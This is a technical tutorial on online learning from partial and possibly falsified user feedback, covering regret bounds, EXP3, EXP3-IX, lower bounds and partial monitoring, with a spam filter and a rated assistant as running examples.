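# Online learning from partial feedback when the user may be an adversary

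## The feedback loop and what it means to model the user as an adversary

Online learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a sequence of decisions and uses the feedback from each to improve later ones. The more traditional statistical approach fits a model to a training set and then tests it on a separate test set. An online learner has only one stream of data and must act on each item before learning from it. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) reduces the subject to a loop in which the learner outputs a choice, incurs a loss and receives some feedback on that loss. The aim is to keep regret small, where regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and the total loss of the best single choice over the same rounds.

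The idea has roots in game theory. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces it to James Hannan, who studied repeated play of a known game in 1957, and to Baños, who in 1968 studied the harder case of a player who does not know the game and sees only their own payoff. Computer scientists later rediscovered that case and connected it to the "multi-armed bandit", in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines sees only what the chosen machine pays.

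In many online services the feedback comes from people, who may be careless, changeable or hostile. Online learning theory accounts for this by modeling the user as an adversary and proving regret bounds that hold whatever the adversary does. But these bounds apply only to the losses reported to the learner. If the user lies about those losses, low regret on the reported losses is no evidence of low regret on the true ones.

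### One round of the loop

We use two examples throughout. The first is a spam filter that delivers or blocks each message. Its loss is 1 if it delivers spam or blocks good mail, and 0 otherwise. The user reads the inbox and flags any spam there, but never opens the folder of blocked mail. The second is an assistant that gives one of several possible answers to each question. The user rates only that answer, with a thumbs up (loss 0) or a thumbs down (loss 1). Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a language model in this setting that can also reply "I don't know".

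In general, there are T rounds and K actions. A round may begin with an input, such as a message or a question. The user's side then assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to every action. Without seeing these losses, the learner picks one action, usually by drawing it at random from a probability distribution. It incurs that action's loss, observes some part of the losses, and updates its distribution.

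A real user reads the assistant's answer before rating it. These steps can still describe that user if we assume they have already decided how they would rate each possible answer. In the protocol of Lee and colleagues, the adversary picks a question and a correct answer, which determine a function that assigns a rating to every possible reply. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not on the current reply.

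### Regret and mistake bounds

No algorithm can promise a small total loss, because some users will give a thumbs down to everything. Regret allows for this by subtracting the cost of the best fixed action. Write ℓₜ(a) for the loss of action a in round t, and aₜ for the action the learner took. Then

regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

Against the user who rejects everything, both terms equal T and the regret is zero. For a less trivial case, suppose the assistant can answer briefly or in detail, and take three rounds:

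| Round | Loss of a brief answer | Loss of a detailed answer | Learner's choice | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | brief | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | detailed | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | detailed | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | | 2 |

The learner's total loss was 2. Its loss would have been 2 if it had always answered briefly and 1 if it had always answered in detail, so its regret is 2 − 1 = 1. A learner that happened to choose detailed, brief, detailed would have had a loss of 0 and a regret of −1. Regret can be negative because it compares the learner with the best single action used in every round, not with the best action for each round.

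A good bound shows that regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T. If regret is at most √T, for instance, it is at most 10 after 100 rounds (0.1 per round) and at most 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round). The learner's average loss then approaches that of the best fixed action or falls below it. Because the learner draws its actions at random, regret is also random, so theorems either bound its expected value or give a bound that holds with high probability.

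When the right action depends on the input, as it does for the spam filter, a fixed action such as "deliver everything" is a poor standard. Regret instead compares the learner with the best rule in some class, where a rule maps each message to a verdict. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class is right about every message, so the best rule's loss is zero and regret equals the number of errors. The natural guarantee is then a mistake bound, which caps the expected number of errors over all sequences of inputs and all choices of the correct rule. In the agnostic setting, there may be no perfect rule, and the learner is judged by its regret against the best one.

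*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives a simple mistake bound. The learner starts with K rules, one of which is perfect, and follows the majority of the rules that have not yet erred. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were also wrong, and it discards them. The perfect rule always remains, so the learner makes at most log₂ K mistakes. With 1,024 candidate rules, a spam filter makes at most ten mistakes, however many messages a spammer sends and in whatever order.

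### What the learner gets to see

That argument implicitly assumes full feedback, meaning that after each round the learner sees the loss every action would have produced. An investor who buys one stock in the morning has full feedback, since the evening prices show how all the others did. With full feedback, the learner would see all six losses in the table above.

Under bandit feedback, the learner observes only the loss of the action it took. The assistant in the table observes losses of 1, 1 and 0, which are not enough to calculate its regret. If the detailed answer had also failed in round 1, the total loss of detailed answers would be 2 and the regret would drop from 1 to 0, but the assistant would have observed the same losses. A bandit learner therefore has to sometimes take actions that look inferior to find out whether they still are. The standard algorithm, EXP3, does this by random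 sampling.

A spam filter gets one-sided feedback. When it delivers a message, the user's reaction reveals the true label, which determines the loss for both delivering and blocking. When it blocks a message, it gets no feedback, so it can't tell whether it made a mistake. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a person who must taste or discard each apple in a sequence and finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. The paper also gives a more serious example, in which a prediction that someone will reoffend keeps that person in prison, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

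Bandit feedback and one-sided feedback therefore limit the learner in different ways. A bandit learner always knows its own loss. With only two labels, that is as good as full feedback, because learning that a guess was wrong reveals the right label. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi shows the contrast using ten labels, where a wrong guess still leaves nine candidates. A one-sided learner gets either full feedback or none, depending on its own choices. The halving argument fails for this learner. If most of the surviving rules wrongly block a certain newsletter, the filter blocks it every week and never receives evidence against those rules, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

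### What "adversary" assumes

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi define the adversary as "the mechanism setting the sequence of gains for each arm", where an arm is an action. Their example is a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine at every moment, possibly with malice. The adversary need not be malicious; the term means that a proof makes no assumption about how the losses arise. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), a paper on prediction with guaranteed error rates, similarly describes the adversarial model as making "almost no assumptions" about how the losses arise.

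If an inequality holds for every possible table of losses, it holds for whichever table a particular user produces. The same theorem therefore covers a user who rates harshly when tired, contradicts last week's ratings, shares the account with a teenager, or loses interest in the subject halfway through. It also covers a user whose ratings are independent random draws, and Orabona points out that an algorithm prepared for the worst case can often still get the best available guarantee in such easy cases.

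A regret bound can hold for any user, even an adversarial one, but it only guarantees that the assistant does nearly as well as the best fixed action or rule, which may itself do badly. If the user rates answers by tossing a coin, for example, every fixed style of answer fails about half the time, and so does an assistant with low regret. The bound holds for this user but is of little use to them. A regret bound is most useful when some fixed action or rule would have done well.

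Adversaries differ in what they may respond to and in how far they may distort the feedback:

- An oblivious adversary fixes all losses before the first round, so nothing the learner does can change them.
- An adaptive adversary may set each round's losses in the light of the learner's past actions, as happens when a news site's selection of articles gradually alters what its readers like.
- A self-interested user also reacts, but in pursuit of an aim of their own, like a bidder who adjusts to the reserve price in a repeated auction, and that aim need not conflict with the learner's.
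- An adversary limited by a budget may falsify the feedback, but only by a total amount C over all rounds.
- A partly dishonest crowd mixes users who report truthfully, and whom the learner cannot identify, with others who may report anything.

Only part of this list ranks adversaries by strength. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) describes the oblivious adversary as the weakest it discusses. An adaptive adversary can do everything an oblivious one can, and more. A self-interested user is an adaptive adversary with a known kind of motive, which, if anything, makes the learner's task easier. The budget and the crowd instead concern whether the feedback is true.

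Regret is also harder to interpret when users adapt. The formula evaluates the best fixed action using the losses that actually occurred, although the user might have behaved differently if the learner had played that action all along. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe this as a comparison in which the player "somehow manages to secretly play" the alternative while the adversary keeps reacting to the original. They propose replacing it with policy regret, which lets the user react to the alternative.

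### Losses the user chooses and losses the user misreports

Two users can give the learner the same signal, a thumbs down on a detailed answer, for different reasons. The first dislikes long answers. The rating is that user's true loss, however unreasonable the taste, and an assistant with low regret on the ratings serves this user about as well as any fixed style could. The second found the answer useful but voted it down anyway, perhaps to steer the assistant, so the true loss is 0 and the reported loss is 1.

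A loss can be real even when an attacker causes it. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) places an attacker between the environment and the learner. In one example, the attacker floods the learner's chosen route through a computer network with dummy packets, and the learner suffers a real delay. The paper separates this from a variant in which the attacker changes only what the learner observes, not the reward it earns. Fake clicks and fake reviews fit the variant better.

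The table of brief and detailed answers shows how false reports can hide regret. If the true losses stay the same but the user would report a loss of 1 for every detailed answer, the total reported loss over the three rounds would be 2 for brief answers and 3 for detailed ones. An assistant that always answers briefly then has regret 0 on the reports, but its true regret is 2 − 1 = 1. If the three rounds repeat until T rounds have passed, its regret on the reports is still 0, while its true regret grows linearly, as T/3. The user never actually makes a false report, because the assistant never gives a detailed answer.

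Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove a general result of this kind. An attacker who alters the observed losses by a sublinear total amount can lead any learner with sublinear regret to choose a target action in all but a sublinear number of rounds, even if the target is a poor one. The learner's regret guarantee still holds when regret is measured on the altered losses, because the learner sees only reports and behaves as it would if those losses were real.

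We cannot bring a lie under the existing bounds by treating it as just another choice of losses. Di and Gu (2026) give two reasons in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. The first is particular to their model, where each action is a vector and its reward must be a linear function of that vector. An attacker who sees the action before altering the report can break the linear pattern, and then no reward function chosen beforehand could have produced what the learner saw. The second reason applies far more widely. They measure regret on the clean rewards, but the learner sees the altered ones. This problem remains even with more feedback. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), the learner sees a loss for every action in every round, but the adversary may still falsify those losses, and regret depends only on the true ones.

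When an algorithm learns from many users, dishonest users can harm honest ones. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, imagines a marketplace that learns to recommend merchants with good reviews, and a merchant who pays for good reviews. Recommending that merchant meets the algorithm's objective but leaves honest customers worse off. A bound on the total reported loss does not protect honest users, because the low losses that dishonest users report can offset the high losses of honest ones. Christiano writes that the guarantees of learning theory "often cease to be meaningful" when users can manipulate the objective.

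No algorithm can avoid this without further assumptions. Suppose every brief answer draws a reported loss of 0 and every detailed answer a reported loss of 1. In one world the reports are true, and in another they are reversed, so the true loss is 1 for brief answers and 0 for detailed ones. The learner receives the same reports in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it answers briefly in n of T rounds on average, its true regret is T − n in the first world and n in the second, and at least one of these is T/2 or more. A sublinear bound on true regret therefore needs an assumption that relates reported losses to true ones, such as a cap on the total falsification or a group of users who report honestly.

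## Choosing at random and reweighting what is seen

We assume for now that every report is true, so low regret on the reported losses means low regret on the actual losses. The learner still sees only the loss of the action it took, and the user may know exactly which algorithm it runs. The learner can still achieve sublinear regret, but only if it chooses its actions at random.

### Why a predictable learner fails

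A deterministic learner's past observations determine its next action, so a user who knows the algorithm can predict that action. Suppose that in each round the user gives the predicted action a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. Over T rounds, the learner loses T. Only one action has a loss of 1 in each round, so the total losses of the K actions also add up to T, and at least one action has a total of T/K or less. The learner's regret is therefore at least T − T/K. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 9,000.

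An assistant might start with brief answers, keep its style after a thumbs up, and switch after a thumbs down. A user who dislikes brief answers in odd rounds and detailed answers in even rounds will then reject every answer. Using either style throughout would have failed only half the time.

This user doesn't need to watch the learner. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* states the result for an oblivious adversary, who can run the deterministic algorithm and set every loss before the first round. Full feedback wouldn't help the learner either, because the argument doesn't depend on any losses being hidden.

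The spam filter's halving learner was also deterministic, yet it made at most log₂ K mistakes because it took a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. The user could make the vote wrong only by making at least half of the surviving rules wrong, whereas each loss in the table above counts against only one action. Voting also helps when no rule is perfect. The weighted majority algorithm, which shrinks a rule's vote after each error instead of discarding the rule, makes little more than twice as many mistakes as the best rule, plus a term proportional to ln K. But if the best rule is wrong in a tenth of all rounds, making twice as many mistakes means that regret can still grow linearly with the number of rounds.

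Choosing at random takes away the user's advantage, because the user may know the probability of every action but must set the losses before the learner draws an action. If each round the learner picks uniformly among ten actions and the user gives one action a loss of 1 and the others 0, the learner's expected loss is only 1/10 per round.

Random choice alone is not enough, since a learner that always picks uniformly never learns anything. Thompson sampling, a popular method for losses that follow fixed distributions, takes each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) constructed an environment where the actions' average losses move but the gaps between them stay fixed, and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret in it. The learner also needs a way to interpret its observations that doesn't assume stable losses.

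### EXP3 step by step

With full feedback, the Hedge algorithm solves the problem. It gives every action an initial weight of 1 and, in each round, draws an action with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies the weight of each action a by exp(−η ℓₜ(a)), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. An action's weight therefore shrinks exponentially with its total loss, and the actions with the lowest totals end up with most of the probability.

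A bandit learner can't make this update because it knows only one of the K losses. EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", runs Hedge on estimates of the losses instead. The algorithm is due to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the estimates as a way to turn bandit feedback into "imaginary full information feedback". Each round has four steps:

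1. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the probability pₜ(a) of each action.
2. Draw an action aₜ from these probabilities and observe its loss ℓₜ(aₜ).
3. Estimate the loss of the action taken as ℓ̂ₜ(aₜ) = ℓₜ(aₜ) / pₜ(aₜ), and the loss of every other action as 0.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(−η ℓ̂ₜ(a)).

Only the weight of the action taken can change, because the estimates for all other actions are 0. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) uses this by storing the weights in a tree of partial sums, so the learner doesn't have to go through every action in every round.

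The estimates look strange at first. An action that the learner didn't take gets an estimate of 0, which is usually too low, and the action it did take gets an estimate that is usually too high. These errors cancel on average. The learner takes action a with probability pₜ(a), so the expected value of the estimate is

E[ℓ̂ₜ(a)] = pₜ(a) · ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) + (1 − pₜ(a)) · 0 = ℓₜ(a).

The estimate is therefore unbiased. If an action has a loss of 1 and a probability of 0.1, its estimate is 10 in one case out of ten and 0 in the other nine, which averages to 1. This technique is called importance weighting. It works only if the user sets the losses before seeing the draw. Otherwise, ℓₜ(a) would depend on the draw and the calculation would fail. The technique corrects for losses that the learner did not see, but not for losses that a user falsified.

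The estimate is right on average but has a high variance. Its expected square is pₜ(a) · (ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a))² = ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a), which has no upper limit as the probability falls. If an action has a loss of 1 and a probability of 0.01, its estimate is 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is about 10.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose the assistant chooses among K = 10 styles of answer over T = 10,000 rounds. The usual learning rate is η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), or about 0.00679. All weights are initially 1, so each style starts with a probability of 0.1.

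In round 1 the assistant draws style 3 and gets a thumbs down. The estimated loss of style 3 is 1/0.1 = 10, and its weight becomes exp(−0.00679 × 10) ≈ 0.934. The weights now add up to 9.934, so style 3 has a probability of 0.934/9.934 ≈ 0.0941, and each of the others has 1/9.934 ≈ 0.1007.

In round 2 the assistant draws style 3 again and gets another thumbs down. The estimate is now 1/0.0941 ≈ 10.63, slightly more than before, because style 3 was slightly less likely to be drawn. The weight of style 3 becomes 0.934 × exp(−0.00679 × 10.63) ≈ 0.869, and its probability falls to 0.869/9.869 ≈ 0.0881. The probability of each other style rises to about 0.1013.

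If the assistant had received a thumbs up in either round, the estimate would have been 0 and no weight would have changed. Under EXP3, a good action becomes more likely only when other actions fail and lose weight. The size of each update also depends heavily on the probability of the chosen action. If style 3's probability later falls to 0.01, a single thumbs down gives an estimate of 100 and cuts its weight by almost half.

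### The regret bound

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, Wₜ. This sum starts at K and shrinks whenever the learner observes a loss, but it can never fall below the weight of any single action. If some action has a low total loss, its weight stays high, so the learner can't have lost much either.

To make this precise, note that in each round the sum changes by the factor

Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(−η ℓ̂ₜ(a)).

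For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2, so the factor is at most

1 − η Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a) + (η²/2) Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

Only the action taken has a nonzero estimate. The first sum is therefore exactly ℓₜ(aₜ), the learner's own loss, and the second is ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ). Now take logarithms, use ln(1 + x) ≤ x, and add up all the rounds. The logarithm of the final sum of weights is at most

ln K − η Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) + (η²/2) Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ).

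It is also at least the logarithm of the final weight of any one action a, which is −η Σₜ ℓ̂ₜ(a). Combining the two and dividing by η gives

Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σₜ ℓ̂ₜ(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ).

The last step is to take expected values. On the left, the estimates are unbiased, so the true losses of action a replace them. On the right, the variance enters. The learner takes action b with probability pₜ(b), so the expected value of ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ) is Σ_b pₜ(b) · ℓₜ(b)²/pₜ(b), or Σ_b ℓₜ(b)², which is at most K. The probabilities cancel. An action with a tiny probability has a wildly variable estimate, but the learner takes it so rarely that it adds no more to the bound than any other action. Hence

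expected regret against action a ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

A small learning rate makes the first term large because the learner is slow to abandon bad actions. A large one makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to noisy estimates. The two are equal at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), which gives the bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state for EXP3:

expected regret ≤ √(2KT ln K).

For the assistant with ten styles, this bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round. If the best style fails in 20% of rounds, the assistant fails in at most 26.8% of them on average, whatever order the failures come in. If T isn't known in advance, the learner can use a decreasing learning rate, √(ln K / (Kt)) in round t, which raises the bound to 2√(KT ln K), or about 960.

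Under full feedback, Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓₜ(a)² replaces the variance term in the same argument, and it is at most 1 instead of K. Hoeffding's lemma, a slightly sharper inequality, then gives a bound of √(T ln K / 2), or about 107. Seeing only one rating per round makes the bound more than six times as large with ten actions, and about twenty times as large with a hundred.

### Why no learner can do much better

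Part of this gap is unavoidable. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for every learner there is a bandit problem in which its regret is at least √(KT)/20, even if the user is not hostile. In their proof, each action succeeds or fails by an independent coin toss, and one action, unknown to the learner, is slightly more likely to succeed than the rest.

*How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Dani and Hayes, 2006) gives the intuition for why regret can be of order √(KT). With T rounds and K actions, the learner can try each action only about T/K times. Over that many tries, chance alone moves an action's success rate by about √(K/T), which hides an advantage of similar size. A learner that can't find the better action misses this advantage in most rounds, so its regret is of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT).

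In the running example, the learner can try each style about 1,000 times. An advantage of √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.032 is only twice the standard deviation of an average over 1,000 coin tosses, and with nine other styles, one may well look as good by luck. If the learner missed the advantage in every round, the shortfall would total about 316.

The formal proof compares the learner's behaviour in two worlds, one in which all actions are equally good and one in which action i is slightly better. The learner can tell the worlds apart only by observing action i, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of observations grows only with the number of times it takes that action. In the first world, the learner takes some action at most T/K times. If that action is the better one in the second world, the learner takes it hardly more often there than in the first.

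Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, find a similar limit on how quickly a learner can stop taking bad actions. They consider algorithms guaranteed to take an action with probability at most γₜ whenever its average reward so far trails another action's by more than γₜ. Under full feedback this is easy, because the learner knows all the averages. Under bandit feedback, γₜ can't shrink faster than 1/√t, because the learner has to keep trying an action to know that it is still bad, and the guarantee limits how often it can do so.

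### Removing the logarithm

EXP3's bound exceeds √(KT) by a factor of order √(ln K). Audibert and Bubeck closed this gap in 2009 with a family of algorithms called INF, for "implicitly normalized forecaster". Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF belongs to this family. It uses the same importance-weighted estimates as EXP3 but converts them into probabilities differently. If L̂(a) is the total estimated loss of action a, the probability of a is

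p(a) = 4 / (η(L̂(a) − x))²,

where the algorithm picks the number x that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under EXP3, an action's probability falls exponentially as its estimated loss grows. Here it falls only with the inverse square, so the learner goes on sampling actions that look bad, and their estimates stay less noisy.

The resulting bound is 4√(KT) + 1 for every T, and the learner doesn't need to know T in advance. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,266, compared with 960 for EXP3. The new bound is smaller only when ln K exceeds 4, which means about 55 actions or more. These are worst-case guarantees, however, and in Zimmert and Seldin's experiments with random losses, Tsallis-INF clearly outperformed EXP3. A more important advantage when the user may be harmless is that its regret grows only with the logarithm of T if the losses follow fixed distributions with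 a single best action. The learner doesn't have to know which kind of user it faces.

Users who set losses by tossing coins can already force regret of order √(KT), so an oblivious adversary who chooses the losses freely can raise the worst case by at most a constant factor. The question is less settled for adaptive adversaries. Audibert and Bubeck conjectured that no algorithm can remove the logarithmic factor from the expected regret against them.

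### What an expected value hides

The proof above bounds the expected regret against each action a separately. This is enough if the user is oblivious, because the best action is then fixed before the first round and we can take a to be that action. An adaptive user can make the best action depend on the learner's random draws. The largest of the K expected regrets, known as the pseudo-regret, may then be far smaller than the expected value of the actual regret.

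Pseudo-regret can be much smaller than actual regret. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin in every round. The user sees the first choice, then gives that action a loss of 1 in every later round and the other a loss of 0. The learner's total loss is about T/2. Before the first round, each action is equally likely to be the one given the losses, so its expected total loss is also about T/2 and the pseudo-regret is 0. But in every run, one action has no loss after the first round, so the actual regret is about T/2.

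EXP3 would quickly learn to avoid the high-loss action in this example, but Dani and Hayes show that a subtler user can exploit it too. They consider EXP3 with two actions and a little uniform exploration. In each round, the user calculates the probability p that the learner will take action 1. If p is below a small threshold α, the user assigns a loss of 1 to action 2 and 0 to action 1. Otherwise, the user reverses the losses. Each loss the learner observes pushes p back towards the threshold, so the learner mostly takes action 2.

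While p is below α, the learner observes a loss in almost every round, and p rises above α after a predictable time of about 1/α rounds. While p is above α, the learner observes a loss only when it takes action 1, which it does with probability about α in each round. This wait also averages about 1/α rounds, but its length varies greatly. Only action 1 has a loss during these waits, so over many cycles the regret against action 1 fluctuates widely, while the regret against action 2 stays close to its small average. The actual regret is the larger of the two, so it is high whenever the regret against action 1 fluctuates upwards, and it is never very low. Its expected value is of order T^(3/4) with the usual parameters, and no choice of parameters brings it below order T^(2/3).

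These results still measure regret on the losses that actually occurred, which leaves out how the user would have reacted to other actions. They show that even under this definition of regret, EXP3's expected-value guarantee doesn't cover an adaptive user.

Large fluctuations are also a problem with an oblivious user, because a user who runs the assistant once gets a single outcome, which may be far from the average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi calculate that even with some uniform exploration, an action's total estimated loss can have a variance of order T^(3/2), which gives a standard deviation of order T^(3/4). At T = 10,000, that standard deviation is on the order of 1,000, while √T is 100.

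### EXP3-IX and bounds that hold with high probability

A bound that holds with high probability for all K actions at once solves both problems. It applies to whichever action turns out to be best, even if the user chose that action in response to the learner's draws.

EXP3.P was the first algorithm with a bound of this kind and of order √T. It works with rewards instead of losses and adds a small bonus to each action's estimated reward, with a larger bonus for actions it is less likely to choose. It also chooses uniformly at random in a fixed share of rounds. In the running example, this share is about 5%, or 500 rounds, and in these rounds the learner still sometimes chooses bad actions after it has identified them. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* builds on EXP3.P because that algorithm's guarantee covers adaptive adversaries.

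Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that the forced exploration is unnecessary. His algorithm, EXP3-IX, is identical to EXP3 except for a small constant γ in the estimate:

ℓ̃ₜ(aₜ) = ℓₜ(aₜ) / (pₜ(aₜ) + γ).

The letters stand for "implicit exploration", a method that Kocák, Neu and colleagues introduced for a related problem in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (2014). *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as "merely pretending to explore". Unlike forced exploration, which changes the probabilities with which the learner acts, implicit exploration changes only the estimates.

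Neu recommends γ = η/2, which is about 0.0034 in the running example. For an action with a true loss of 1, the estimates compare as follows:

| Probability of the action | EXP3 estimate when taken | EXP3-IX estimate when taken | Average EXP3-IX estimate | Standard deviation, EXP3 | Standard deviation, EXP3-IX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.7 | 0.97 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
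| 0.001 | 1,000 | 228 | 0.23 | 31.6 | 7.2 |

The new estimate is too low on average, and the bias is greatest for the actions the learner rarely takes. These actions look better than they are, so the learner chooses them somewhat more often. In exchange, no estimate can exceed 1/γ, or about 295, and the standard deviation stays moderate.

The bias also makes it very unlikely that the learner will greatly overestimate an action's total loss. This is the dangerous error, since it could lead the learner to give up on the best action. Neu's proof starts from the fact that 2γℓ̃ₜ(a) is at most ln(1 + 2γℓ̂ₜ(a)), where ℓ̂ₜ(a) is the ordinary EXP3 estimate. The expected value of exp(2γℓ̃ₜ(a)) is therefore at most 1 + 2γℓₜ(a), which is at most exp(2γℓₜ(a)). It follows that exp(2γ Σₜ(ℓ̃ₜ(a) − ℓₜ(a))) has an expected value of at most 1, even if the user sets each round's losses in response to earlier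 draws. A nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds K/δ with a probability of at most δ/K. Adding up the K actions, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(a) − Σₜ ℓₜ(a) ≤ ln(K/δ) / (2γ) for every action a.

The learner also underestimates its own losses, by up to about γKT in total. With γ = η/2, this equals the variance term in EXP3's bound, and the result is roughly twice that bound plus a term for the confidence level. With probability at least 1 − δ,

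regret ≤ 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT / ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

In the running example, regret stays below about 2,450 with 95% probability, compared with about 3,100 for EXP3.P. Both figures are far above EXP3's 679, which limits only the average regret, and only for an oblivious user. The bound grows slowly as the required probability rises, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Raising the probability from 95% to 99.5% adds about 680 to the bound.

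Neu also compared the three algorithms on a simulated problem with ten actions and a million rounds. One action was the best for the first half, and the action that had been the worst became much better in the second. He varied the learning rate from a hundredth to a hundred times its theoretical value and ran each setting 50 times. EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P, and it adapted to the change over a wider range of learning rates than EXP3 did. Lee and colleagues based their language model that can answer "I don't know" on EXP3-IX, citing the large variance of EXP3's regret.

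It remains unclear how much exploration a learner needs. In several of Neu's experiments, his algorithms took every action roughly √T times without being forced to, and he left open whether every near-optimal learner must do the same.

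## How much the feedback must reveal

EXP3 needs to observe the loss of the action it took, but some users reveal less than that. Suppose the spam filter's user stops flagging spam, so the filter learns no more from delivering a message than from blocking it. The filter can still hold a message back and ask the user whether it is spam, but each question annoys the user and adds a penalty of c. Whether the filter can achieve sublinear regret, and how quickly its average regret falls, depends on c.

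Partial monitoring is the general theory of such problems. A game consists of two tables, and the learner knows both. The loss table gives the loss of each action under each outcome. The feedback table gives the symbol that the learner then observes. An oblivious adversary chooses the sequence of outcomes. In each round the learner picks an action and sees only the symbol, not the outcome or even its own loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a spam filter like this one as their example:

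| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if good mail | Symbol if spam | Symbol if good mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Block | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Ask | c | c | "spam" | "good" |

Full and bandit feedback fit the same format when losses take finitely many values. The symbol identifies the outcome under full feedback and is the chosen action's loss under bandit feedback.

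### Local and global observability

Let p be the share of spam among all messages. The average loss per message is p for delivering everything, 1 − p for blocking everything, and c for asking. If c is 0.3, delivering is best when p is below 0.3, asking is best between 0.3 and 0.7, and blocking is best above 0.7. Two actions are neighbours if they tie for best at the border between the ranges of p where each is best. When c is 0.3, asking is a neighbour of both delivering and blocking. If c is 0.8, asking is never best, and delivering and blocking are neighbours that tie at p = 0.5.

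To find the best action, the learner only has to estimate the differences in loss between neighbouring actions. It doesn't need the losses themselves, because adding the same amount to every action's loss doesn't change the regret.

A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate these differences from the symbols of some set of actions, however bad those actions are. It is locally observable if the learner can do this for each pair of neighbours using only that pair and any other actions that are equally good wherever the two tie. With c = 0.3, the game is locally observable because asking reveals the label and belongs to both pairs. With c = 0.8, the game is only globally observable because the filter can compare delivering with blocking only by asking, and asking has an expected loss 0.3 higher than either when they tie.

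To state this formally, write ℓ(a, i) for the loss of action a under outcome i and Φ(a, i) for the symbol. The cell of an action is the set of probability distributions over outcomes under which it is optimal. Two actions are neighbours if their cells have full dimension and meet in a boundary of one dimension less. Neighbours a and b are globally observable if some function v of actions and symbols satisfies

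Σ_d v(d, Φ(d, i)) = ℓ(a, i) − ℓ(b, i) for every outcome i,

where the sum runs over all actions d. They are locally observable if this is possible with v(d, ·) = 0 for every action d that isn't optimal on the whole boundary between a and b.

For delivering and blocking, we can set v(ask, "spam") = 1, v(ask, "good") = −1 and all other values to 0. The learner can also use v to estimate the difference in loss by importance weighting. If it takes action d with probability pₜ(d) and sees symbol s, then v(d, s)/pₜ(d) is an unbiased estimate.

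### Four possible rates

The minimax regret of a game is the regret of the best possible algorithm against the worst possible sequence of outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the minimax regret of every finite game has one of four orders. It is 0 if the game has no neighbours, because one action is then always best. If the game has neighbours, the order is √T if the game is locally observable, T^(2/3) if it is only globally observable, and T if it is neither.

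The filter can illustrate all four classes. Each row below is a complete game. The two numbers are the losses for spam and for good mail, and the brackets show the feedback the filter receives.

| Class | Deliver | Block | Ask | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1, 0 (nothing) | 0, 1 (nothing) | 0, 0 (label) | 0 |
| Easy | 1, 0 (nothing) | 0, 1 (nothing) | 0.3, 0.3 (label) | √T |
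| Hard | 1, 0 (nothing) | 0, 1 (nothing) | 0.8, 0.8 (label) | T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | 1, 0 (nothing) | 0, 1 (nothing) | not available | T |

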